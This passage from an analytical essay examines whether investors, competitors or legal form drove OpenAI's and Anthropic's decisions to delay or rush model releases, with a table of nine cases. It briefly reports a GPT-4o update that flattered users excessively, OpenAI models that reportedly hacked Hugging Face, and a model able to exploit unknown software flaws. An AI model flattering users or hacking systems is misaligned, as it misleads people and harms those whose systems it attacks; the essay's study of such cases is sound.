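The same November filing warned that Anthropic may "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, which would trigger extra safety rules. The company could therefore face these rules in its first year of reporting to public investors.

### Customers and rivals

Recent results suggest that customers can hurt a lab faster than stockholders can. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to several Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, and people inside the company blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

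These cases show that rivals' releases matter, so a lab that waits four months may permanently lose customers. In the example, if existing sales fell by 10% a month during the delay and half of the lost business never came back, the company would lose about another $6 billion over the following year, more than the delay's original cost. But OpenAI lost momentum after releasing a model, so a delay could protect sales if the extra testing makes the model more reliable.

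Anthropic's success with business customers fits the idea that buyers will pay for reliability, but does not prove it, since companies may choose Claude mainly for its coding ability. Extra safety testing may also do nothing for the qualities that customers notice. For example, preventing a model from helping to build a weapon does not make it better at accounting.

### What executives and departing staff have said

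People inside the labs describe strong commercial pressure but seldom trace it to a particular investor. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company must order computers years ahead, while its future sales are still uncertain. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. If so, the company has kept a financial margin that could also cover the cost of a delay. However, Amodei had an interest in sounding prudent, and the company's computing commitments have grown a great deal since then.

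Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike knew the company well, but he had lost the dispute he was describing and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter that described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma did not say which decisions this pressure had affected.

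Neither of them described an investor demanding that a lab release a model. Leike criticized priorities that managers had set themselves, and a manager who has already planned for a launch date, a funding round and a computing bill does not need an investor to explain the consequences of missing the launch date.

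## What companies did when caution was costly

Managers may order a delay even when they expect investors and customers to punish the company for it. There is enough evidence to examine nine decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted, all at OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies chose caution in five of them and shortened testing or loosened a promise in the other four.

| Decision | Who decided | At stake | Stated reason | Other possible explanation |
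| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4 before release, August 2022 to March 2023 | Management | About seven months of sales | Safety work and fear of a race | The product needed the time anyway |
| OpenAI postpones a free model, July 2025 | Management | About three weeks, few direct sales | Nobody can recall a downloadable model | A strong new Chinese rival |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, February 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | A $200 million contract, then contractors' Pentagon work | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Reputation with staff and customers |
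| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to partners, April 2026 | Management | Nine weeks of general sales | The model's hacking ability | Scarce computing power, or marketing |
| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold cryptographic findings, December 2026 | Both companies | Scientific credit | Danger to systems in use | Government pressure |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week, May 2024 | Management | A launch the day before Google's conference | The tests were sufficient | Competition |
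| OpenAI gives some testers of o3 only days, April 2025 | Management | An earlier release | Automated tests are faster | Competition |
| OpenAI adds a clause on rivals' releases, April 2025 | Management | Freedom to keep pace | Rivals can change the level of risk | The old rules had become expensive |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | The board, after consulting the trust | Freedom to keep pace | A lone pause could make the world less safe | The promise was about to become costly |

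None of the stated reasons is a duty to stockholders, and there is no public evidence that an investor or a court ordered any of these decisions.

### Two delays at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch, partly because a hasty release could push other developers to cut corners. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that delaying six more months would reduce that danger further, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

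It is hard to say how much of this time was a sacrifice. The work done in those months made GPT-4 a better product, and from November 2022 OpenAI could sell ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. Microsoft also put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official launch.

In 2025, OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. On July 11, days before the launch date, Sam Altman postponed it for more safety tests because OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it on August 5. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, it stayed below the company's "High" threshold.

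The published tests support OpenAI's stated reason for the delay. But the model was free, so waiting three weeks cost OpenAI little. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had also released a strong open model the same week, which would have given OpenAI a reason to keep improving its own model even if the tests had raised no concern.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

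Anthropic stated in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a major model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction and that catastrophic risk from the model remained low. Management could have sold the model without breaking the company's own rules.

WaveSpeed, a vendor of AI services, lists $100 million in usage credits for the partners and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter in which the restriction began and ended, so its accounts show no obvious drop in sales.

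Adepu reported in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told its investors the real problem was a shortage of computing power. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the timing fits it, since news of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX came in May, between the restriction and the public release. A shortage alone, however, would not explain why Anthropic chose partners who could use the model for defence, when it could have sold limited access to whoever paid most.

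Others suspected that the warnings were marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard them as scare-mongering, since Anthropic put a version of the model on general sale only two months later. But the independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

The public version, Fable 5, is the best evidence for Anthropic's account. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards, and in June it released the model with new ones. Safety, limited computing capacity and publicity could all have been reasons for the nine-week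 wait, and no public evidence shows whether Anthropic would have waited for safety alone.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides later disagreed about its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

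In his February 26, 2026 statement, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how much Anthropic had already done for the military but refused to give in to the department. According to a copy on an effective altruism site, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

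The department then applied the label. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

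On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

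The $200 million contract turned out to be small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 was earning that much in little more than a day. The designation could cost far more, since a contractor that cannot use Claude for Pentagon work may choose another supplier for all its work. Amodei accepted that risk after the department had explained it, which makes this the clearest case of a lab knowingly accepting a financial cost for a safety position. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers who shared its view.

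Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not affect this cost, because that status protects directors from stockholders and the punishment came from a customer with government powers.

### Restraint under government pressure

The government also stopped Anthropic from selling a model it had decided to release. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied. DW reports that the government lifted the order on June 30 and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

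This is the closest thing to a real test of a sudden halt, though it lasted only about a seventh as long as the four-month delay. Anthropic survived it easily and held a record share offering in November. But customers could still use its older models, and investors knew that the halt came from Washington. Investors might have worried more if Anthropic's own reviewers had lost confidence in the model.

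Government pressure also complicates the cryptography case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 affect cryptography in use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause this research, so the secrecy may be partly due to the agency as well as the companies' own caution.

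A lab that withholds a paper loses prestige but few sales. Holding back the unreleased models that found the weaknesses would be a harder decision. So far the companies have announced safeguards meant to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

### Shorter tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

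In August OpenAI published its assessment, which rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk, a level at which its framework allowed release. The evidence therefore supports the charge that OpenAI rushed, but not that it released a model its own rules prohibited.

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that some people testing the o3 model had less than a week, compared with as much as six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could be true, since software can run in hours tests that once took a team weeks. But automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of, and extra weeks are most useful for finding others.

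### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements in response to a rival's release. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The public should therefore hear about any use of the clause, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

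Anthropic made a larger change. Its original September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower ones.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

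The main argument is about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

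In the worked example, this argument holds if a rival already sells a model that gives attackers most of the same help, so that the four-month delay lowers the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. Waiting would then save the world an average of $2 billion and cost $4 billion. But every lab can make the same calculation about the others. If two labs will each wait only when the other does, neither waits, even if both would be better off if they delayed together.

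Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

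If the company in the example led its nearest rival by two months, the promise would cover at most two of the four months its reviewers wanted. If a careless rival were level with the company, neither promise would apply. Anthropic could still choose to wait, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and the board approved the change through the policy's own procedure. The critics have a stronger point about timing, because Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the old promise would have become hard to keep.

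Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect. It later concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for speeding up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The policy rewrite must have been under way for some time, so the shared date is weak evidence that the model prompted it, but the timing does show that the old promise was close to applying.

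Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has since become stricter in one respect. An April revision let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). However, the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document. California therefore probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the policy.

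### Competitors and stockholders

Competitors feature in these decisions far more than stockholders do. Both written retreats refer to rivals' conduct, and the reports of rushed testing attribute it to a race to release. The longest wait, for GPT-4, came before ChatGPT's success drew the rest of the industry into that race.

Stockholders could still be part of the explanation, because a delay can cost them money by sending customers to a rival. But a lab with no stockholders would face much of the same pressure if its managers accepted the argument in OpenAI's Charter for staying at the cutting edge. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without regulation. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, yet their leaders gave much the same reason.

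Most of the cautious decisions cost little relative to the size of the companies making them. OpenAI's free model would have earned little, and Anthropic grew quickly while it restricted Mythos Preview. Since 2023, neither company has publicly documented voluntarily delaying a finished model for four months when it could have sold it immediately.

### Why the record misleads

Most of the evidence of caution comes from the companies' own announcements, while the evidence of rushed testing comes largely from unnamed employees. Both sources are biased, because a company rarely announces that it refused its reviewers' requests for more time, and an employee who thinks the testing was adequate has little reason to call a reporter.

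Suppose a lab's reviewers ask for more time on 20 models, and managers agree eight times and refuse 12 times. If the company announces every delay it grants and nobody leaks the refusals, the public sees eight requests and eight delays. The table can also undercount delays. It omits the two that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested, because the committee's chair did not name the models.

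OpenAI has disclosed one case in which it released a model update despite testers' concerns. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had launched the update anyway because test users liked it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. It admitted this after the fault had become obvious to the public. A similar decision that caused no visible harm would probably have stayed private.

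The table also cannot isolate the effect of legal form, because companies of the same form behave differently. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both Delaware public benefit corporations preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, cut safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%.

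Even that contrast does not show that Anthropic had become less careful. If most of the blocked questions were harmless, Anthropic had only removed false alarms. The companies were also in different situations, since OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer and Anthropic had restricted its strongest model months earlier.

### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether legal form affects caution, researchers would need a list of every major release decision, including those in which nobody asked for a delay. For each decision, the list would have to show how much time reviewers requested, how much they received and who decided. Someone would have to record this before the release, since memories change once a model has proved harmless or dangerous. Sharma proposes that, before releasing a model, a company record its reasons for overriding a pause. Outside evaluators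 with access to the company could check such records without publishing trade secrets.

The comparison would also have to be between companies with similar models and finances. A lab that is six months ahead loses less by waiting than one that is behind, and a lab with $250 billion loses less than one that must raise money next month. The comparison should also account for the founders' views, because people who worry about AI may choose a public benefit corporation for that reason and might have been equally cautious at an ordinary company.

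Studying one company before and after a change of legal form would reduce this problem, because many of the same people stay. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and xAI's loss of benefit corporation status by May 2024 are candidates. But competition, revenue and the models' abilities changed quickly around those dates, and any of these could explain a difference in caution.

The sample would also need to be large. Suppose public benefit corporations grant 80% of reviewers' requests for more time and ordinary corporations grant 60%. Researchers would need about 80 requests from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards. If each group had two labs and each lab received ten requests a year, collecting them would take four years.
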